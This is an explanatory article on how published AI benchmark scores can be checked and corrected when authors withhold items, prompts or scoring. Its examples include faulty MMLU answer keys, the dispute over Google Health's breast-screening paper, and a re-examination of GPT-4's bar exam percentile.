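# Correcting published AI evaluation results when the data, prompts and scoring are undisclosed

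## What a reported AI score depends on, and how published results are corrected

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Its result is a score, such as the 87% of exam questions a model answers correctly, or a comparison, such as a model repairing more software faults than its predecessor. Researchers publish these results in journals and at conferences, companies announce them when they release a model, and leaderboards (public rankings) collect them. Some of the results are wrong. Science has an old procedure for correcting errors, in which a critic examines the evidence and writes up the fault, the authors answer, and the journal attaches a notice to the paper if one is due.

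The procedure assumes that the critic can examine the evidence. For an AI evaluation, the evidence is the set of questions or tasks (*items*), the full text that the model received with each (the *prompt*), the exact model version, the software that ran the test (the *harness*), the model's raw answers, and the *scoring method*, meaning the rule, program, person or second model that marked each answer. Authors often keep some or all of these *materials* private, and they can have good reasons. For example, a question that is public today may be in the training data of next year's models, which can then answer it from memory. A result that no outsider can check may still be true, but it is hard for someone who doubts it to show an error, and hard for the editor who receives the complaint to judge it.

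### From one question to a headline number

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that many groups share. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks which biotic factor (an influence that comes from living things) could affect a population's growth rate. The options are a volcanic eruption, a melting glacier, the destruction of the ozone layer and a sudden fall in the animals available as food. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the ozone layer is not alive. The right answer is the fall in food animals, so a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

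For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 5,700 MMLU questions and sorted the errors into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong answer key. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. One econometrics question, for example, refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Anyone who has the question and answer key and knows something about the subject can find such errors without access to a model.

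A score also depends on the prompt. A model can be given the same question alone, after several worked examples, or with an instruction to reason first, and the choice can change the score in a direction that is hard to predict. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) gives a small example from grading, where a language model marked the answers. An instruction not to reward long answers lowered its agreement with human marks from 92% to 89%, because it began to treat length as a sign of correctness. A reader with the full prompt can spot errors such as a missing option, but has to run variants to learn how much the wording matters.

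A score also depends on which model answered. A name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias, and the provider can point it at a newer model without telling anyone, so only the provider knows for certain which model was used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, therefore ask authors for the date of the run, which a reader can compare with the provider's list of changes, if there is one.

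Sampling settings control how random a model's word choice is and how long its answers can be. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) limited each of 49 models to 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) per MMLU answer, and counted answers with no recognisable letter as wrong. Most of those failures were long-winded answers cut off by the limit. Readers can allow for this because the paper states the limit. Otherwise, they could detect it only by seeing the raw answers stop mid-sentence.

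The harness matters most for agents, models that work through many steps with tools. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reports in which the same model's scores differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults. The reports used different scaffolds, the code around the model that supplies its tools and determines when it stops. One was the benchmark's official scaffold, whose version had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon with both reports and the code, they still could not tell which number to cite. Both reports could be correct, but an outsider would need to obtain and run both scaffolds to find out.

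Scoring can mark a correct answer wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, a gap in the set-up kept the model grader from running on one set of 376 items. These were all scored by a plain text comparison instead, which failed to match "thirty-two degrees Celsius" with "32 °C". Anyone who has the raw answers can find such faults, and can often fix them without running the model again. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), for example, re-extracted every answer from stored outputs after the first extraction proved incomplete.

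Corrections can change scores substantially. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review the questions, reference solutions and model answers of six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of a faulty grader, solution or question. After the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The second score excludes questions that the experts judged beyond repair, so the two scores do not cover quite the same test, but the 31-point difference is far larger than the gaps in most published comparisons.

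A scoring rule then combines the marks into one number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model earned credit for a family only by succeeding consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only "96%" needs to know which rule produced it. With the mark for every try, the reader could compute either figure.

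A claim that a model beats human experts also depends on how the people were tested. Errors can come from how many took part, what they knew, how long they had, whether they could look things up, and whether the grader treated their answers the same way as the model's. Usually, only whoever ran the human test has records of it.

### Degrees of disclosure

If all the materials are public, an outsider can attempt a *reproduction*, which means using them to get the reported number again. An exact match should not be expected. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* reports a partial rerun in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B changed its final answer in 12.6% to 15.1% of cases, but mean accuracy moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. A ten-point gap between the reported and reproduced scores therefore needs explaining, but a gap of half a point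 is weak evidence of anything.

A *replication* tests the same claim with new or rebuilt materials. It requires less from the original authors but is less conclusive, partly because the models keep changing. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford revisited 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings either no longer held or had become much weaker. A failed replication on a newer model may therefore provide no evidence about whether the original authors measured the older model correctly.

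Most results are not fully disclosed. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes MMLU questions with the option each model chose, so outsiders can check the answer keys and recount the scores, but they can't rerun the test. For another benchmark, the lab's site shows the correct answer, each system's response and the share of systems that answered correctly (44% for one item), but omits the question because the original source withholds it. Outsiders can still recount the score and catch a grader that rejected a matching answer. In principle, they can't check whether the key is right without the question, but raw answers can reveal part of it. One response on the site names actors and a television series that the hidden question concerned. This is one reason the owner of a private test may not want to release raw answers either.

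Other authors publish a sample. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of their prompts, which lets a reader judge the style of the items and, if the sample is representative, estimate the rate of faults in the rest. Under *controlled access*, named outsiders inspect or run the materials on agreed conditions, and everyone else has to rely on their findings. The least informative reports give only a score and the model's name, so an outsider can do little more than consider whether the score is plausible.

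### What open items made possible: the MMLU answer keys

MMLU is at the open end of this range, and people are still finding errors in it. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a preprint on the subject. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. They could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all of them. Gema and colleagues' review had already covered 34 of the disputes, so 29 of the errors were new.

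One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases, but agreement among models can't replace an expert, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with the 26% to 27% expected by chance. Agreement can help people find questions to check, but it misses many wrong keys. Of 85 that Gema and colleagues' review had already corrected, the twelve models unanimously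 disagreed with only 34, so a search that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51. Models may have memorised some of those questions along with the wrong answer. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation when models did at least as well on faulty questions in law and formal logic as on sound ones.

If the items had been private and Yue and Vance had seen only the key and the models' answer letters, they could have counted the 69 disputes but not settled any of them, because that takes the text of the questions. The benchmark's owners could have settled them if they had thought to check.

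Such errors change the order of models in some published comparisons but not in others. The 61 questions that all twelve models answered correctly but were marked wrong on lowered each score by the same 1.1 percentage points, so restoring those marks doesn't change the order. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. A model checked the answer keys, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, went over every objection. Of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, 65 had a doubtful key. Dropping every doubtful question raised all the scores by two or three points and changed the order only for two models that had been tied. But *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford AI Lab post, reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second on one benchmark after a revision. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the MMLU virology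 questions they analysed, and accounting for those faults moved one Llama model from sixteenth place to a tie for first. Only three points had separated sixteenth from first, and when scores are that close, a few bad keys are enough to reorder them.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, from May 2026, is an attempt to measure how much of this information authors give. They took twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions or exercises, and scored each paper and its public code on five fields:

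- benchmark identity: which version, which subset of items, which version of the grader
- harness specification: the scaffold, its tools, its stopping rule and the computing environment
- inference settings: the model, the sampling method, the number of tries and the date
- cost: the tokens, time or money that the run consumed
- failure breakdown: counts of the different ways in which the system failed

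Each field was scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent papers averaged 0.38. The older papers averaged 0.66, not counting the harness field, which does not apply to them. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its computing environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. Several used a version label, which someone can later attach to different software.

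In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, removing the harness field would slightly lower the agent average, to 0.36, so that field does not pull the average down as they suggest. The cost field does more to widen the gap between the agent papers and the older ones, and its scoring looks uneven. MBPP, one of the older papers, received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench received none for reporting its training time. Without the cost field, the averages are 0.47 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the older ones, a slightly smaller gap.

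With only twelve papers, the audit is a pilot, as its two authors say, and a single auditor scored the papers in one pass. The full text of two agent papers failed to load, so the auditor worked from the abstract and the code repository, which may have lowered their scores. The audit found omissions but no false statements. A low score does not show whether the experiment was sound. The audit does establish that a reader of these twelve papers, several of which are standard references for agent research, could not work out in full what the researchers had run.

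### The notices that amend the record

A *critique* is any reasoned public challenge to a published result, whether it appears in a journal or on a blog. A *comment* is a critique published by the journal that carried the paper, and a *reply* is the original authors' published answer. Neither a comment nor a reply changes the paper. The journal need not take a side, so readers may have to weigh the arguments themselves.

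The other notices come from the journal and attach to the paper itself. A *correction* changes an error in a paper whose main findings stand, such as a score that was a point too low because of a faulty grader. An *addendum* supplies missing information, such as the date on which the authors ran the model. An *editor's note* is a short, often temporary alert that the journal is looking into a concern. An *expression of concern* is a more serious warning that the paper may be unreliable, issued while the question is unresolved. A *retraction* means that readers should stop relying on the findings, though the paper normally stays online with the notice attached. Choosing among these notices is hard when the editor can't see the evidence, a problem discussed later.

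These ways of correcting a result all require an editor, and a large share of AI results now appear where there is none. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where builders establish what their models can do. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases by 11 major builders in 2025 and the 231 benchmarks those builders highlighted. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one builder, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A critic who doubts one of these scores will therefore often find no score in another builder's announcement to compare it with.

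## Asking for the materials, and judging the reasons for refusal

A critic who suspects an error in a score but can't see the materials has to ask the authors for them. A request for "all data and code" is easy to turn down, because a good reason for withholding one item, such as patients' X-rays, can seem to justify refusing everything. It is better to ask for each item separately, starting with those that are easiest for the authors to share and most useful for checking the score.

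### What to ask for, and in what order

| Material | What it lets a critic check | What giving it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, dates of the runs, sampling settings | Whether a rerun would test the same model in the same way | A few lines of text |
| Prompts, with the items blanked out if necessary | Unclear instructions, the answer format, unequal treatment of models | A file the authors should already have |
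| The mark for every item and every try | The arithmetic and the margin of error | A spreadsheet that reveals no questions |
| Raw answers | Answers cut short, right answers marked wrong | Possible clues to private questions |
| Scoring code, with any prompt given to a grading model | Whether the marks follow the stated rule | Some tidying up |
| A random sample of items, with the answer key | How common faulty questions and keys are | Those items, if they become public |
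| All items | Every question and key and, with the rest, a full reproduction | Possibly the future use of the test |

Authors seldom publish even the settings in the top row. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results in one database, covering 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature, which controls randomness, for 93.9%, though each is a single number. The database copies many results from leaderboards, so it may lack settings that some authors gave in a paper, but a critic will often have to ask for them first.

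The prompts matter partly because they show the answer format. OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a version of a virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which the model picks one correct option. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the two models on a harder version, in which they had to find all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been too easy to show the difference. OpenAI had stated the format, but readers had no way to know how much it affected the scores.

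Marks for individual items help readers judge a result without revealing the questions. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 390. The published scores, 80% and 78%, don't show how many questions only one model got right. If only A was right on 12 questions and only B on 2, luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because two equally good models would split those 14 questions at least that unevenly about once in 77 comparisons. If only A was right on 60 and only B on 50, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five.

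When the critic asks for a sample of questions, someone other than the authors should draw it at random, because the authors will be tempted to pick their best ones. If 3% of a large test's questions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has less than a 5% chance of containing no faulty questions, so finding none is fairly strong evidence that the fault rate is below 3%.

Checking a claim about human experts also requires asking how many people took the test, what training they had, how long they got and which version they answered. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemistry and biology tests. Reed and colleagues added some from other publications, and the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But, as they note, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so the comparison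 on that test favors the model.

### How authors respond to requests

The best evidence on requests for data comes from medicine, where many journals require authors to state whether others can have their data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles that 333 journals had published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these articles, the authors had said they would share their data. Gabelica and colleagues wrote to all of them to ask for it. Only 254 replied, and 122 of those, nearly half, sent the data. The other 1,670 (93%) declined or, in most cases, did not answer.

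Newer figures are only a little better. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors of clinical studies who had offered data on request. Of these, 137 answered and 43 were willing to share. The abstract reports that 31% "ultimately provided access", but that is a share of those who answered, and the share of everyone contacted is about 10%. Even 10% may be too high, because Archer and colleagues asked only whether the authors were able and willing to share, without requesting the data.

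Requiring papers to include a data statement doesn't necessarily make the data available. In *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* (2026), a study of 998 dentistry papers, 80% of the papers in journals that required a statement offered the data "on reasonable request", and only 6% linked to a repository. David Moher of the University of Toronto, who studies journal policies, told Times Higher Education that journals should stop accepting such promises: "Data sharing is not access to data upon request" (*Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, 2026). He also argues for enforcement in *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026), which cites a review of 37 reanalyses of shared clinical-trial data, 13 of which reached a different interpretation from the original paper.

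Requests for AI evaluation materials may do somewhat better than this, since a file of model answers usually contains no patient data and takes little work to send. Still, a critic should expect silence. That is the main reason to make the request in writing and date it, so that the critic can later report, for instance, that the authors had not supplied the model version after 90 days.

The request should also be specific. The critic could ask, "Which model version produced the 71% in your main results, and on what dates did you run it?", which takes a minute to answer. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, received 11 refusals in one group of trials. Five of the authors who refused lacked ethics approval to share, but three declined because they did not understand the project, and a clearer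 letter might have prevented those three refusals. If authors can't send something, the critic should ask what they are withholding, why, and who else could inspect it. Under Springer Nature's *Research data policy*, authors who can't make data public must still state whether it is available and on what conditions, and the publisher's code policy applies the same rule to code.

Copying the editor on the request puts it in the journal's files, where it will matter if the critic later complains, but probably won't make the authors more willing to share. When Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten investigators for data, four refused, and a reminder that the journal required sharing changed none of the four replies. In a 2023 copy of its policy, Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and its sister journals, told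 readers to contact the chief editor if authors refused them materials. If the editor could not resolve the matter, the journal could refer it to the authors' funders or attach a formal statement to the paper that readers had been unable to obtain the materials. Cambridge University Press also allows for a correction or notice in extreme cases. Some authors will take the copy as a threat, so it helps to add a sentence explaining that it is for the record.

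Editors do not always act when promised data are withheld. In *Promised Data Unavailable?* (2026), Nuijten describes her group's attempt to check a trial of mindfulness therapy whose authors had promised to put the data in a university repository for use "for any purpose". The group wrote to them for almost six months without an answer, then turned to the journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*. The journal replied that it encouraged sharing but could not require it, and suggested writing to the authors again. After nine months the group still had no data. Nuijten makes a narrow complaint that seems right. Whatever the journal's rules on sharing, the paper contained a statement that had proved false, and the journal could have corrected it to say that the data are not available.

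### Google Health's breast-screening paper

The best-known request for materials in medical AI began in January 2020, when *Nature* published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020). The Google Health team reported that its system surpassed human experts at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). On American data, it cut false positives (healthy women flagged as having cancer) by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives (missed cancers) by 9.4. On British data, it cut them by 1.2 and 2.7 points.

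*Nature* received a critique by 1 February and published it as a comment in October, under the title *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020). The critique argued that nobody outside Google could check the results for errors, though it did not claim to have found any. The system combined three neural networks, and the original paper left out many of their hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. For two of the three networks, it did not give the length of training or the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, the random alterations the team made to training images.

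McKinney and colleagues had not released their training code because, they said, it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They considered their written description detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software. The critics answered that small details of code can change a result, and that Google could have released the code anyway, with documentation and a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. They also asked for the trained model. The critics accepted that patient data, such as the images Google held under licence, may have to stay private. In that case, they wrote, McKinney and colleagues should release the model's predictions and the correct labels, and at the very least let some independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis.

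*Nature* printed a reply by McKinney and colleagues alongside the comment. They thanked the critics for pointing out the missing hyperparameters and supplied them in an addendum to the paper, along with more detail on augmentation. The British images came from the OPTIMAM database, which any researcher could apply to use, and another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with Google but not with the public. They added that much of the code was already public, and that most of the rest moved data around Google's computers and would be of little use to anyone else.

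Google's researchers gave several reasons for refusing to release the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might misuse it if it circulated without oversight. Questions of legal liability were unsettled. The researchers also gave a commercial reason, that developing medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture". Finally, an attacker might be able to extract information about patients from the model. The critics had anticipated this risk and suggested differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise so that a model reveals very little about any one person. But developers normally apply it during training, so Google would have had to train a new model, possibly a less accurate one. The new model's performance would not have settled whether the published figures were right.

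The critics obtained the missing hyperparameters, but Google and the hospital kept the remaining code, the trained model and the American images. The reply did not address the request for predictions and labels, which would have been the most useful for checking the result. To recompute the American figures, an outsider needs only a table of the system's prediction, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis for each woman, with no images, code or model. The hyperparameters help other researchers build a similar system, but those researchers can't train the same one without the American images, and a different score from a similar system would not show that Google had measured its own incorrectly. The addendum improved the description of the method but left the American result about as hard to check as before.

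Both sides had reasonable arguments. The medical-device argument is a good reason not to give working software to every hospital that wants it, but it does not explain why a research group could not run the model under an agreement. Benjamin Haibe-Kains said in a press release from UHN (2020), the Toronto hospital network where he works, that a study others can't learn from has "little to no scientific value". That seems too strong, because if a closed system misses fewer cancers than radiologists, that is worth knowing. In 2020, however, readers had to take Google's word for the American figures.

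### What each reason for refusal covers

A reason for refusing should fit the critic's specific request. Most of the usual reasons are arguments against making material public, and they are much weaker against showing it to one inspector who has signed an agreement.

Patient privacy justifies withholding images and medical records, and sometimes the trained model. As Haibe-Kains and colleagues insisted, it does not justify withholding code that contains no patient data. Predictions and diagnoses without names or dates are usually safe to release, though they could identify someone in a very small group of patients. Authors who received data under an ethics approval may need to go back to the ethics board before releasing anything, so it is fair to ask whether they have.

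Authors who license their data from someone else can't give it away, but they can name the owner, explain how to apply, and list the IDs of the records they used, so that another licence holder can assemble the same test. This doesn't help much if the owner refuses all applicants. Google's proprietary chip designs caused a long dispute of this kind, which a later section covers.

The wish to keep test items out of training data is specific to AI, and it is a strong reason not to post the questions and answers online. Epoch AI, for example, keeps most of the problems in its FrontierMath test private. But a model can't learn the answers from a version number, a prompt with the question blanked out or a column of marks. As Reed and colleagues point out, the owner can even publish a single example and keep the test private, because this gives away only one question and readers can learn a lot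 about the others from it. Once the owner retires the test, there is little reason to keep the rest private.

A question about making a virus more harmful may contain information that nobody should publish, and a good answer certainly would. This justifies blacking out parts of the text, but usually not all of it. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example. With even one question, the pathogen's name removed, readers could have seen whether the test required recalling facts or reasoning and planning, which would be more worrying.

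Trade secrets are harder to judge. A company may have spent a great deal on its model or the scaffold around it, and competitors would benefit from seeing either. This can justify keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the internal design private, but it rarely justifies withholding the marks or the wording of a standard test. Trade secrecy is also a weaker reason in a journal than in a product announcement, because journal authors are asking for scientific credit, which other scientists give on the understanding that they can check the work. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote that without its key materials the Google paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

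Outsiders can't run code that depends on internal software, but they can still read it, so releasing it is still useful. A reader may find that the program drops certain cases before computing the score, or that it gives one model more tries than another. Preparing code for release takes time, especially removing passwords and the names of internal systems, but lack of time is a better reason to delay release than to refuse it.

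### Partial remedies

For the hardest cases, Nuijten suggests that a scientist travel to the authors' institution and reproduce the results on a computer with no internet connection. Under this or any less strict form of controlled access, the authors should not be able to choose an inspector who owes them a favour, or to veto an unwelcome finding.

Another remedy is for a neutral party to organise a new test. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes one for Mia, a commercial system that reads mammograms. The company ran Mia on a secure platform that held the images and that the company did not control. It could not see which women had turned out to have cancer, so it could not adjust the predictions to fit. This arrangement protected both the company's software and the patients' privacy. The evaluation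 also found that Mia's performance varied on images from a make of X-ray machine on which nobody had evaluated it before, and the company received some further data to recalibrate the threshold at which Mia flags a case. A test like this is a replication, so it can't show whether an earlier paper reported its own numbers correctly.

When a neutral party tests a language model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question in the test. The owner of a private test therefore has to trust the developer not to keep the questions, get it to sign a promise not to, or persuade it to let the neutral party run the model elsewhere.

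A sealed deposit preserves the evidence until someone has a good reason to open it. The authors leave the materials with a third party, such as a university library, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a dispute arises two years later, whoever opens the deposit can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the authors published the hash.

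A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was published. The questions may still be bad, the answer key may be wrong, and the developer may have trained the model on the whole file. The hash doesn't even show that the model took this test. The deposited file would need to contain the raw answers to show that, and a dishonest author could have invented those before the file was hashed. A hash that the authors publish after a complaint also can't rule out changes they made before publishing it.

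The method is more useful if authors hash every item separately and publish a numbered list of the hashes. A critic then picks, say, 100 numbers at random, and the authors show those items to the critic or to a neutral party, who checks them against the list. The authors can't substitute better questions once they know which numbers the critic chose. They need to add a long random string to each item before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who guessed a question could hash the guess and confirm that it was in the test.

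The same numbered list can include the mark for each item. Outsiders can then compute the margin of error and see whether two models fail on the same questions, all without seeing the questions. They still need the questions to check the answer key.

### What STREAM and Evaluation Cards ask for

Two recent proposals set out what a report should contain when its authors can't release everything. The first, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a checklist for company reports on chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies. A report can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the number of items, the scoring method, the number of runs and at least one example question with an answer.

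The example question can be heavily redacted. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in their model example, but a reader can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol in four parts, assumes a high-security laboratory, and is of about average difficulty for the test. When a company considers a detail too sensitive or too valuable to publish, it can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The company then loses no marks for the omission. This is a sensible compromise, but its worth depends on how independent the body is and how closely it examined the material. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it honestly.

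Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They sent their assessments to the three companies for comment before finishing. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report, and seven by none. No report gave an example question or fully described how the testers had prompted the model and what tools it had. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not trying to follow it. Still, each report included useful details that the other two left out, which makes it hard to argue that those details had to stay secret.

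Evaluation Cards, the project behind the database of 102,000 results, is more lenient. Reuel and colleagues do not require authors to fill in every field, and they give no grades. When information is missing, the card shows policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and shows researchers a list of the missing settings. A critic can use that list as a first draft of a request.

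If an outside group has run the same test, it may be worth writing to that group as well, since it has its own prompts and raw answers and may have less reason to withhold them. Reuel and colleagues' cards included results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outside testers had filled in only 16.6% of the basic settings on average, but the developers had filled in none.

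## Testing the claim without the original materials

A critic whose requests go unanswered can still test a published claim. The easiest methods use only the published numbers and require almost no assumptions. Others require rerunning the model or writing a new test, which means guessing some details of the original evaluation. The more a critic has to guess, the less they can conclude about the original result from a disagreement.

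### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Some reported scores are arithmetically impossible. On a test of 150 questions with one try each, a model can get 129 right (86.0%) or 130 right (86.7%), but it can't score 86.3%. Psychologists use the same reasoning in the GRIM test, which flags averages that the stated number of participants could not have produced. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes GRIM and a related tool, statcheck, which recomputes p-values from the other statistics in a paper. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) Nuijten and colleagues applied statcheck to about a quarter of a million p-values and found that around half of the papers they came from contained at least one that didn't match the statistics reported with it.

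The critic can't tell from an impossible score what went wrong. The 86.3% would be possible if the model had four tries at each question (518 right out of 600), or if the authors left out four questions on which the software crashed (126 out of 146). OpenAI made a similar omission when it ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The critic can conclude only that the score doesn't match the test as described, which is a good reason to send the authors a short question. The check is also useless on large tests, because any whole-number percentage is possible with 100 questions or more, and any percentage with one decimal place is possible with 1,000.

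When a paper reports several scores for the same test, a critic can check whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a system reads scans from 100 people who are ill and 900 who are healthy, and the paper reports that it recognised 90% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. The system was then right about 90 + 720 = 810 people, an accuracy of 81%. If the paper reports an accuracy of 85%, the scores are inconsistent. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this check into a general procedure for tests with two possible answers. In its simplest form, a program goes through every possible number of correct answers in each group and looks for a combination that gives all the reported scores after rounding. If there isn't one, it is certain, not just statistically likely, that either the scores or the description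 of the test is wrong.

Fazekas and Kovács's software covers 20 common scores. It needs the reported scores, the rounding and a description of the experiment, such as the make-up of the dataset (*mlscorecheck*, 2023). In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), they found inconsistencies in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers. An earlier version of the method was applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. Most of those papers ranked algorithms by figures that were not directly comparable, even though the researchers had used the same images.

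A reader can sometimes do such a check by hand. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model's accuracy varied by 0.17 across 12 differently worded prompts, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.005. Twelve numbers with that standard deviation can't be more than 0.03 apart, so 0.17 is probably a typo for 0.017. The error is harmless, because the smaller number would strengthen the paper's argument that prompt wording matters less than people think.

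None of these checks can show whether a number came from the reported experiment, as *Beyond fabrication* points out, so an invented score will pass if its arithmetic is consistent.

A critic can also check whether a claimed improvement exceeds the benchmark's noise floor, the size of difference that chance could produce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does this for MT-Bench, a set of 80 items on which a language model grades the answers, and finds that none of 17 published improvements exceeds the noise floor. Some of those improvements may well be real, but 80 items are too few to show it.

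### Recomputing the comparison: GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The way a critic checked this claim is still useful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, began by accepting the score and asking which test takers the model had outscored.

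GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. OpenAI cited no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam, Martínez found a footnote according to which a chart from a recent sitting put the model near the 90th percentile. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

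February is an unusual month to choose, because most people who take the exam then already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median score on the February 2019 chart is about 264, compared with 282 for July. On the latest July chart Martínez could find, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, about 23% of test takers nationally are repeating the exam. Nobody publishes the distribution of scores for first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated it, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8 in official figures, and the exam's designers scale the essays to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about 287.6. Martínez then calculated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate, which, together with the average, fit only one width of bell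 curve.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

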